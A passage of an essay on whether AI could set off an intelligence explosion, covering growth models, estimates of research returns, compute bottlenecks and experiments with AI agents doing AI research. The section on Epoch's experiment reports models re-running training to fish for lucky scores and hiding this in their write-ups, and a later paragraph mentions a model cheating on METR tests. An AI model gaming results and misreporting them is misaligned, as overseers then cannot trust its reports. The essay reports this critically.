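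Getting there requires fitting infinitely many trips into a limited time, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero, and it has to do so fast enough. If the first trip takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the total still grows without limit, although very slowly. A thousand trips take about seven and a half years, and a million take about fourteen. If each trip instead takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into two years.

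Ord's theorem is that a singularity happens if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to an infinite one. In one of his examples, each trip multiplies capability by 2^A, which is extremely fast growth, but there is no singularity because the nth trip takes 1/n units of time, and these times add up to infinity. In another, the nth trip adds only 1/n to capability but takes 1/n^1.01 units of time. This process improves much less per trip but still reaches infinite capability, because its generation times shrink very slightly faster and so add up to a finite total.

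Capability can grow faster than exponentially without ever becoming infinite. Suppose it grows by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on. After a year it is about 310 times its starting level, and the growth rate is still rising, but capability remains finite however many months pass. In the standard equation, any growth faster than exponential leads to a singularity. Ord shows that this results from the form of the equation, and that once loops take time, growth can easily be faster than exponential without a singularity.

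In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a singularity in which each doubling takes less time than the last. It is essentially the speed explosion that Chalmers later discussed, in which successive doublings of computing speed take 2, 1, ½, ¼, … years and speed becomes infinite after 4 years.

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month, perhaps because someone has to make and install the chips. The first five doublings happen as before, but the sixth takes a month instead of three weeks, and every later one also takes a month. The table shows speed as a multiple of its starting value, with a six-month minimum for comparison.

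| Time elapsed | No minimum | One-month minimum | Six-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 years | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 years | infinite | 64 | 16 |
| 5 years | – | 262,144 | 64 |
| 6 years | – | about 1 billion | 256 |

Either minimum removes the singularity, but speed still grows 4,096-fold in the fifth year with a one-month minimum, compared with fourfold with a six-month minimum. In practice, how short the loop can get therefore matters more than whether there is a singularity.

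Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI might redesign its own harness in seconds, but it would soon run out of improvements if nothing else about it changed. Better training methods take months to produce gains, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. He suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

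### How an explosion might level off

If each trip around the feedback loop multiplies capability by about the same factor and has a minimum duration, Ord expects an explosion to go through several phases. At first, humans do the research and progress is exponential. As AI takes over more of the work, trips get shorter and the growth rate rises, so progress is faster than exponential. Once the trips are as short as they can be, progress becomes exponential again, but at a higher rate than when humans did the research. Finally, progress slows as AI approaches some ceiling.

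The simplest equation for the last two phases is the logistic one:

dA/dt = kA (1 − A/K)

K is the ceiling, and k is the growth rate when A is far below K. When A is 1% of K, growth is only 1% slower than it would be with no ceiling, and when A is half of K, growth is half as fast. The early part of the curve therefore gives almost no information about how high the ceiling is, and people living through it could easily mistake an S-shaped curve for an endless exponential, or the other way round.

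An explosion might stop at a ceiling below the greatest intelligence that physics allows. Ord lists possible ceilings, such as the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do, gaps in the training data, and shortcomings of the AI that started the process. Two explosions could even end at different levels, so it would be a mistake to assume that an explosion would produce something close to perfectly rational.

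### Delay near the threshold

A nuclear reactor shows how much a delay can matter when a process can barely sustain itself. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split more atoms. If each generation of neutrons is 1.0006 times as large as the one before, the number of neutrons doubles about every 1,155 generations. If a generation lasts a thousandth of a second, doubling takes just over one second, which is too fast for a person to control. But a small fraction of the neutrons, well under 1%, come out seconds or a minute late. If these raise the average generation time to a tenth of a second, doubling takes nearly two minutes. Late neutrons gave Enrico Fermi's team time to control the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, with a rod that one of them moved by hand.

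The delay affected only how fast the reaction grew, not whether it grew. It also protects people only near the threshold. With a multiplication factor above roughly 1.0065, the prompt neutrons can sustain growth by themselves, so the delay no longer holds it back. AI development could have a similar second threshold. The years it takes to build chip factories will hold back progress if its acceleration depends on better chips, but not if the software loop is strong enough by itself.

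Burtsev puts delay into a model of AI research. The central quantity is a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for the number of people each patient infects:

R = χa / σ

Here a is how strongly better AI could boost research, χ (chi) is the fraction of that boost that survives testing and reaches the next system, and σ (sigma) is how fast research gets harder. If R is above 1, a small extra improvement leads to a larger one on the next trip around the loop. For the simple software loop, with capability measured as the logarithm of efficiency, R equals the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, so r is the closest thing in the growth equation to the gain of a microphone and loudspeaker.

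More money or staff would speed up research in this model without changing R. However much a company spends, an extra improvement can grow by at most a factor of R per trip around the loop. With an R of 1.2 and a trip of six months, for example, it can grow by at most 44% a year. A company could spend heavily and make rapid progress with R below 1, or R could rise above 1 without the company noticing anything unusual for some time. Fast progress on benchmarks alone is therefore poor evidence that the loop has begun to run away.

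In Burtsev's main scenarios, research gets harder as AI approaches a fixed frontier, so R eventually drops below 1 and the runaway phase ends. He compares them with a baseline in which AI has no effect on research and takes 24 years to reach broad competence, then another 72 to reach a much higher level. With the strongest feedback he considers, the first step takes four and a half years and the second less than six months. With feedback so weak that R never reaches 1, AI still reaches the higher level about 22 years sooner than in the baseline. He chose these numbers to illustrate different kinds of behaviour, not to make forecasts, and no one has measured most of them. But the weak-feedback case shows that a loop can shorten the timetable a great deal without running away.

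### What the equations leave open

The models broadly agree on which factors matter: how much AI helps research, how quickly research gets harder, how long each trip around the loop takes, which inputs run short, and where progress reaches a ceiling. They can't supply the values of these factors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a feedback structure "supplies no growth law by itself".

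Near the threshold, even good measurements might not show whether progress will speed up or slow down. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes 12 months. If λ is larger than β by 0.05, the second doubling takes 11.6 months, and if it is smaller by 0.05, the second doubling takes 12.4. Progress accelerates towards a singularity in the first case and gradually slows down in the second, but nobody measures AI progress precisely enough to tell the two apart after two doublings. Ord adds that returns that look explosive over the range people have observed might fall beyond it, and disappointing ones might improve. He would still count returns above the threshold as evidence for an explosion, though limited.

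It is also unclear what A should measure. Researchers don't agree on what intelligence is, and even if they could rank every AI system by intelligence, they would still have to decide how far apart the systems are. As with chess ratings, progress can be exponential on one reasonable scale and linear on another. Ord finds that a singularity depends less on this choice of scale than exponential growth does, because if a quantity goes to infinity, its logarithm does too.

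Some measures can go to infinity without anything dramatic happening, though. Suppose A is the average time an AI works before making a mistake. If the AI stops making mistakes on some type of task, A becomes infinite, but only because the AI's reliability has reached 100%. Ord gives the same warning about the time horizon published by the research organisation METR, a popular measure based on how long people take to do the tasks an AI can complete. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks like those in the test, but the AI might still be poor at learning from experience or having original ideas.

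Software efficiency is easier to define, but it has a related problem. Much recent progress has come from training AI on problems whose answers a computer can check. If that method doesn't carry over to work that is hard to grade, even unlimited efficiency might not produce an AI better than people at everything. A model can therefore describe software efficiency correctly and still be of little use for understanding superhuman AI.

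### Fast growth without a singularity

Ord thinks faster AI progress could be dangerous even without infinite growth. For example, if automation made AI research ten times faster and the speed then stayed the same, the shape of the curve wouldn't change, but each year would bring a decade of progress. He thinks this could be dangerous because safety research and society might not respond quickly enough.

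An explosion, in the sense of years of progress compressed into months, is possible even if r is below 1, because full automation could suddenly increase the number of researchers before diminishing returns slow progress. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers and costs about as much to run as today's AI, one leading company's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of them. Such companies now employ thousands of people.

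A much smaller jump, to a hundred times the workforce, with λ at 0.5 and β at 0.7 (so r is about 0.7), immediately makes research ten times faster. If efficiency used to double every 12 months, the next three doublings take about four and a half months in total. Progress slows from the first day because r is below 1, but it doesn't return to its old pace until software is 100,000 times as efficient, about six and a half years later. These numbers are invented, and a shortage of compute for experiments could make the initial speedup much smaller. But showing that r was below 1 would only rule out self-sustaining acceleration in this model. It would not rule out three years of progress in under five months.

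## Estimates of how strong the loop is

Nobody has yet observed a fully automated AI laboratory, so estimates of r, the returns to research effort, come from data on human researchers. Most estimates count how many times a technology's performance doubled each time the research effort put into it doubled.

### Falling research productivity

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues compared progress with research effort in fields such as computer chips, agriculture and drug development. They found that keeping up the same pace of progress took more and more research. The eighteenfold fall in research productivity that Thorstad cites against an intelligence explosion comes from their work on chips.

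A fall like that is compatible with an r well above 1. Research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, and produced about 21 doublings of chip capacity, so r for chips was about 5.

The chip figure doesn't apply to AI software, though. Returns differ widely between fields, and Chan and colleagues point out that Bloom and colleagues counted spending on equipment as well as people. In a software-only loop, the AI workforce would grow while the stock of chips stayed roughly the same, which makes the relevant r lower.

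### Estimates for AI research

For AI itself, Chan and colleagues rely on *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). Ho and Whitfill took the growth of software efficiency in three subfields from earlier studies, and used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort. Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest. The 90% interval for language models, 1.069 to 3.212, is wholly above 1. The intervals for computer vision (0.727 to 2.094) and reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward (0.380 to 2.708), both include values below 1.

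Computer chess has better data than the other fields, because the ratings of chess programs record progress over time, whereas the other fields offer only an average growth rate. It also has a lower r. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists a central estimate of 0.83 for chess, with a range of 0.53 to 1.12. Chess programs are not much like language models, so this estimate doesn't refute the higher figures, but it casts a little doubt on them because it is the lowest and comes from the best data.

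Counting papers can mislead in either direction. For example, language models use residual connections, an idea that owes a lot to computer vision research, which a count of language papers misses. Ho and Whitfill suspect that effort has grown more slowly outside the leading companies than inside them. If so, a measure that included academic research would show fewer doublings of effort for the same progress, and r would be higher. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, such as better use of tools, and this too makes r look lower than it is.

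Other problems could raise or lower r. The estimates use the efficiency of training, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the efficiency of running them, and nobody knows whether the returns are similar. Nobody knows how to count an AI that gets smarter, either. Ord argues that smarter AI could make the feedback stronger than the equation allows. But intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, which would lower r if intelligence is the output that matters.

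*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, reviews earlier estimates made with the same method. It concludes that returns high enough for faster-than-exponential growth are plausible but not established, and that developers should prepare for them. This conclusion still seems fair.

### From r to a timetable

In a supplement to their paper, Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly fully automated research would speed up. Their averages across the three subfields are a λ of 1.40, a β of 1.01 and an r of about 1.4. In the growth equation, the growth rate of software quality, A, is proportional to A^(λ−β), here A^0.39. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long.

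For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, an estimate of the recent pace of gains in training efficiency. The second then takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and the ninth about two weeks. Progress becomes ten times faster after roughly eight and a half doublings, so they add up nine:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, a year's worth of progress at the old pace takes about five weeks.

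If λ stays at 1.40 and β rises to 1.50, ideas get harder to find slightly faster than the growing workforce can make up for. The exponent λ−β becomes −0.10, and each doubling takes about 7% longer than the one before. The table gives the length of several doublings in months, with the case where λ equals β for comparison.

| β (with λ at 1.40) | r | First | Second | Fifth | Ninth | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
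| 1.01 | 1.39 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 17 |
| 1.40 | 1.00 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 40.5 |
| 1.50 | 0.93 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 5.9 | 7.8 | 54 |

With the higher β, progress after nine doublings is about half as fast as at the start. The 90% intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning include r values of both 1.39 and 0.93, so the method's estimates for those fields are consistent with either a tenfold acceleration or a gradual slowdown.

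The 17-month figure also depends on the sizes of λ and β, not just their ratio. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although duplicated work should make it less than twice as fast. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic, but hope that the ratio is more reliable than either number. If the ratio is right but both numbers should be half as large, r stays the same, but a tenfold speed-up takes about 32 months instead of 17.

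Chan and colleagues also ignore shortages of compute and data in this calculation, so they overestimate the pace of progress if either shortage limits research. But they start from today's pace, which leaves out any sudden jump in the research workforce when AI becomes able to do all the work, so the early months could go faster than they calculate.

### Whether compute would hold research back

If compute for experiments ran short, a million AI researchers might make up for it by choosing experiments more carefully, or they might spend most of their time waiting for chips.

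Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on what AI companies bought to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, which measures how readily a company replaces one with the other when their relative prices change. If the elasticity is above 1, extra researchers can make up for scarce compute. If it is below 1, whichever input is scarce limits progress, and an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as technology improves. They consider that fairly implausible, since human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

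The data consist of 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. This gives an elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute of 2.58, which suggests the two are good substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments close to the size of the leading models instead of raw compute. Those models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation got cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests they couldn't replace it with researchers. The estimated elasticity on this measure is −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would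 mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The two results therefore depend on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the leading models. If a method that works in a tiny model reliably works in a huge one, companies can test ideas with little compute. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already extrapolate from very small training runs and might learn to do it better, but small runs may be a poor guide to what works at the largest scale. Forethought argues that better algorithms would also speed up experiments. That helps if the experiments can stay small. But Whitfill and Wu point out that if experiments must keep up with the leading models, better algorithms reduce the compute needed for both by the same factor, so the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run doesn't change.

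Neither elasticity deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research compute was a third of its training compute in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, which would make research compute about nine times training compute. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the result, but a change in the ratio over the decade would, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the frontier estimate badly wrong.

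Between these extremes, Ho and Whitfill consider a case in which scarce compute slows research without stopping it. The threshold then applies to r multiplied by labour's share of research spending, which they put at about a third. This lowers their estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63, and all their other central estimates also fall below 1.

A bottleneck can also allow a large acceleration before it limits progress. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a common economic formula with an elasticity of about 0.83. Under that formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress by at most about 30-fold, which would fit a year of progress into 12 days. This ceiling is very sensitive to the assumptions. It is 2^5, or 32, if compute and labour have equal weight in the formula, but 1.5^5,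 or less than eight, if compute has two-thirds of the weight.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Growth in compute may also have inflated estimates of past software progress. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of those gains. They took a small modern language model, swapped individual components for older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most of the innovations they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two each, and together the innovations reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

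Much larger gains came from changes that help more as models grow. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a better one. When they extrapolated to the compute that companies used in 2023, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data together accounted for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

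If this is right, some of the progress credited to research came from buying more chips. An AI workforce with a fixed stock of compute would make less progress from the same effort, so historical estimates of r would be too high for a software-only loop. The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, so applying the results to today's leading models, which are thousands of times larger, is a long extrapolation.

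Cunningham and colleagues accept that progress has favoured large scale but suggest another reason. Companies were rapidly adding compute, so they had a strong incentive to look for algorithms that would use it. Researchers with a fixed amount of compute might look for algorithms that get more out of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

A fixed stock of compute may limit experiments more than it limits the final training run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and similar ratios for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of openly released models. Developers seem to need much more compute to work out how to train a model than to train the final version.

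### Efficiency and capability as separate conditions

Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, objects to treating all research labour as interchangeable. The standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo the best AI researcher. He therefore separates efficiency from capability. Efficiency is the amount of research that a unit of compute supplies on tasks AI can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans end up holding research back. If only capability improves, a company spreads the same AI workforce over more tasks. In his model, acceleration sustains itself only if the returns on both exceed 1.

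For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of AI efficiency by that of laboratory staff and gets 1.07. For capability, he starts from METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and attributes a little under half of that growth to software. He estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs humans. This gives returns of 3.45, well above the threshold, but his estimate of how work is spread over long tasks rests on only 15 tasks of more than four hours.

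Tadepalli then drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of draws, and he calculates that knowing its true rate of progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. Estimates of that rate currently differ widely. The fastest of the four he combines would put efficiency returns at about 1.4, while the slowest, which counts only gains that don't depend on scale, would put them at about 0.1.

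This model leaves out compute for experiments, so a serious shortage of it would make an explosion less likely than 49%. Tadepalli also leaves out explosions driven by AI that is better than any human at choosing what to research, and including them could raise the estimate.

### How close the present loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues instead ask how strong the loop is now, while people still do much of the research. They multiply three quantities: the returns to research, the extra research effort from more capable AI, and the extra capability from better algorithms. Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1.

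One estimate puts the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score based on many benchmarks. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to that score. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must at least double research effort, which with continuous compounding means about 15% more research productivity per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so the switch would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

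The actual figure appears to be lower than 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster, but Anthropic staff have since reported a fourfold uplift. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At 15% per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

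Small changes in the assumptions could close that gap. Replacing 1 with Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models, 1.89, lowers the threshold to about 8%, and the loop would already be sustaining itself if the 9% were correct. Cunningham and colleagues also list a recent estimate that algorithmic efficiency is growing tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7%. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but the threshold would be higher if research inputs are growing much faster than they used to, because each unit of input would be producing less progress than Cunningham and colleagues assume. The threshold would also rise if better algorithms add less to capability when compute is fixed, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest.

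The 9% is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate, and a twofold uplift would give only about 4% per point. The staff who reported the fourfold uplift were also describing their own work. In addition, labour is only part of what goes into research. If it makes up a third of the input and compute the rest, quadrupling labour productivity raises total research effort by about 60%, or 3% per point.

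But an average over 16 points is a poor guide to the latest ones. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would have averaged 19% per point, well above the threshold. Their calculation is therefore some evidence that the loop was not self-sustaining over the whole period, but much weaker evidence that it is not self-sustaining now.

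Better data would narrow these ranges, and AI companies hold most of it. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, since almost nothing is public about spending on those systems. Ho and Whitfill would like to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each group discovers, though only a few companies could afford this test at the scale of the leading models. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper substitute, which is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, with twice the compute, and with both.

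## Experiments on AI systems doing AI research

The growth equations assume that AI systems can do a researcher's job. Experimenters have begun to test this by giving AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with software tools) a research problem, a budget and a deadline.

### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which models tried to match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention they had never seen. SDPO improves a language model after its main training run by having it teach itself from its own mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had a strong existing method to beat, 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

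On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and excluded gains that fell outside the task's rules, the figure dropped to 15%, and even that gain seems to have come from methods that were not new to Sol. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. The models had repeated almost identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by luck. If a method does nothing and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will beat the true score by about one and a half points on average. Both models recognised in their reasoning that the repeats would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved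 versions of the model) but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention them at all. Owen and Bye can't tell how much of this was cheating and how much was confusion. Either way, a person has to check every result, which uses up some of the time the AI saves. In Burtsev's model of the loop, this would lower χ, the fraction of AI's help that passes testing and reaches the next system.

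Newer models came out before Epoch finished its write-up. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model, but its training data probably included the SDPO paper. It searched the starting code for the term "SDPO" and built its method on a partial copy of the technique, so its score is weak evidence about whether it can invent anything. Claude Fable 5.1 also seemed to remember the paper, but it gave up on implementing SDPO after several failed experiments. No model matched the original result, even when Epoch gave Fable 5 the paper to read, so the models had trouble implementing a good idea as well as finding one.

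This tested only one invention, and the comparison was demanding because SDPO is a published success, while many human projects fail and nobody hears of them. A typical research team with the same 3,000 hours might not have matched SDPO either. Owen and Bye also think recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

### Open-ended research, graded by the people who did it first

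Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, avoided the problem of prior knowledge by using unpublished research. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, GPU time and access to the open web. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference submission.

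The grades were 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The only engineering problem they needed help with was one software bug. Of the eleven collaborators of the experimenters who answered a question about this beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

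The agents fell short because of poor judgement. Both started with reasonable ideas, similar to the human authors' first ideas, but dropped them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Viet Nguyen, who graded the other paper, complained that the agent had too quickly concluded that no useful signals existed after a few had failed. Neither agent spent even half of its budget for model use, although both had identified that their papers fell short of the standard.

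The agents knew this because each had sent its draft to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision and raised many of the objections that human experts raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing course. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if AI is better at judging research than at doing it, developers could improve its research by using its judgements as a training signal. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have reached the same verdicts.

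Unlike Epoch's models, these agents did not misrepresent their results, and they dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them. Two papers are a very small sample, though, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, so their original setup is less likely to have caused them. They plan to try newer models.

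### Successes on tasks a computer can score

Agents do much better when a computer can score every attempt. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which a team of agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a capable model on examples labeled only by a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI more capable than they are. The agents found better solutions than human experts did, though Kirgis and colleagues describe the human comparison as bounded.

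The setup suited the agents because each one could try at least a dozen ideas a day and get a score for each idea. Anthropic chose small models, with about half a billion and four billion parameters, so that each training run took less than two hours. The models had to make yes-or-no judgements about chat replies, mathematics and code. The experiment included test data of a different kind from the training data, which guards against methods that work on only one dataset. But the experiment can't show whether the same methods help in a leading model, and Gundlach and colleagues' results on algorithmic progress suggest that gains can depend heavily on scale.

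Another popular test is to train a small language model to a set quality as quickly as possible. Kirgis and colleagues list it among the tasks on which agents have beaten expert humans. The company Prime Intellect ran a version without internet access, so that agents couldn't use other people's entries. It found that models differed widely in how they chose experiments, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. No run produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning techniques all resembled published ones.

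I don't think this lack of novelty matters much for the feedback loop. More efficient training frees compute whether or not the idea behind it is original, and small gains multiply. Ten improvements of 10% each make training about 2.6 times as efficient. The main uncertainty is whether agents would run out of known ideas to combine.

PostTrainBench, a benchmark that Rank and colleagues published in March 2026, is closer to the software loop because it tests how well an AI agent trains other models. The agent gets a small language model and a fixed amount of time to make it better at answering questions, and a program scores the result. The benchmark covers one stage of building a model, with the goal set in advance.

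Lu and colleagues described the AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI, in *Nature* in March 2026. Without a goal set in advance, it comes up with an idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. Chan and colleagues note that one of its papers passed peer review at a workshop of a top conference. The developers had submitted three papers and withdrew the successful one by prior agreement.

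Workshop review is relatively easy to pass. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) puts the acceptance rate of a typical workshop at about 70%, compared with 25–30% for the main programme of a top conference. If that rate held here, one acceptance from three papers would be below average. Review is also partly random. NeurIPS twice sent the same papers to two separate committees, and Kirgis and colleagues report that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The AI Scientist shows that a machine can get from an idea to a finished paper without a person doing the research, but not that it can do so reliably or that the paper is worth having.

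### Programmers with and without AI

AI can also speed up research by helping people who remain in charge of it. The best-known evidence comes from two randomised trials by METR (2026). Experienced programmers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task.

In the first trial, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). The second trial began that August with better tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning programmers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

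By then, however, many programmers didn't want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR probably made this worse by cutting the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants didn't submit some tasks because they might have had to do them without AI. One programmer avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. With AI, eight take nine hours each and two take one hour each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 74, a saving of 26%. If the programmer keeps the two most improved tasks out of the trial, the experimenters measure a fall from 80 hours to 72, a saving of only 10%.

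METR therefore thinks its later figures probably understate the benefit, and calls them very weak evidence of how large it is. Some programmers also worked on something else while an agent was busy, which made their hours hard to count, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. The 4% is not a reliable measure of AI's effect on programming today. Programmers' own estimates of their speedup aren't a good substitute, since METR's first trial showed that they can be quite unreliable.

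A newer design compares two AI models, so no one has to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster and were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot did not measure how either group would have compared with people working without AI. But the difference between successive models is more useful for understanding the feedback loop, which runs away only if each new model contributes enough to the work on the next. The pilot's main limitation is that it covered only one task, whose result was easy to measure.

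### Tests that are running out of room

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) updated the measure with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

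METR needed longer tasks because models had been passing nearly all the old ones. Researchers estimate a model's horizon by finding the task length at which it starts to fail, which requires tasks it fails. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the January 2026 version had 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the other 26 times. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 soon afterwards got a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Models now pass nearly all of some other tests too. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) calls SWE-Bench, a standard programming benchmark, effectively saturated after a model scored 93.9%.

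If task length keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow tenfold in a year, and testers will need tasks of about ten working weeks by late 2027. Timing one person on one such task takes ten weeks, and a reliable average needs several people, so testing will be expensive. Cheating also makes measurement harder. METR (2026) found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated the model's cheating.

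The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that equal multiples of time aren't equal steps in difficulty. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

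AI models still have plenty of room to improve on tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR (2026) had earlier found Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but thought the model unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

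However, Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems were better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed, in at least some situations. This is compatible with the failures above, because picking the best idea from a list is easier to practise and score than coming up with the list. It suggests that "judgement" covers several skills, and that AI may acquire some well before others.

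### Choosing problems and passing on the gains

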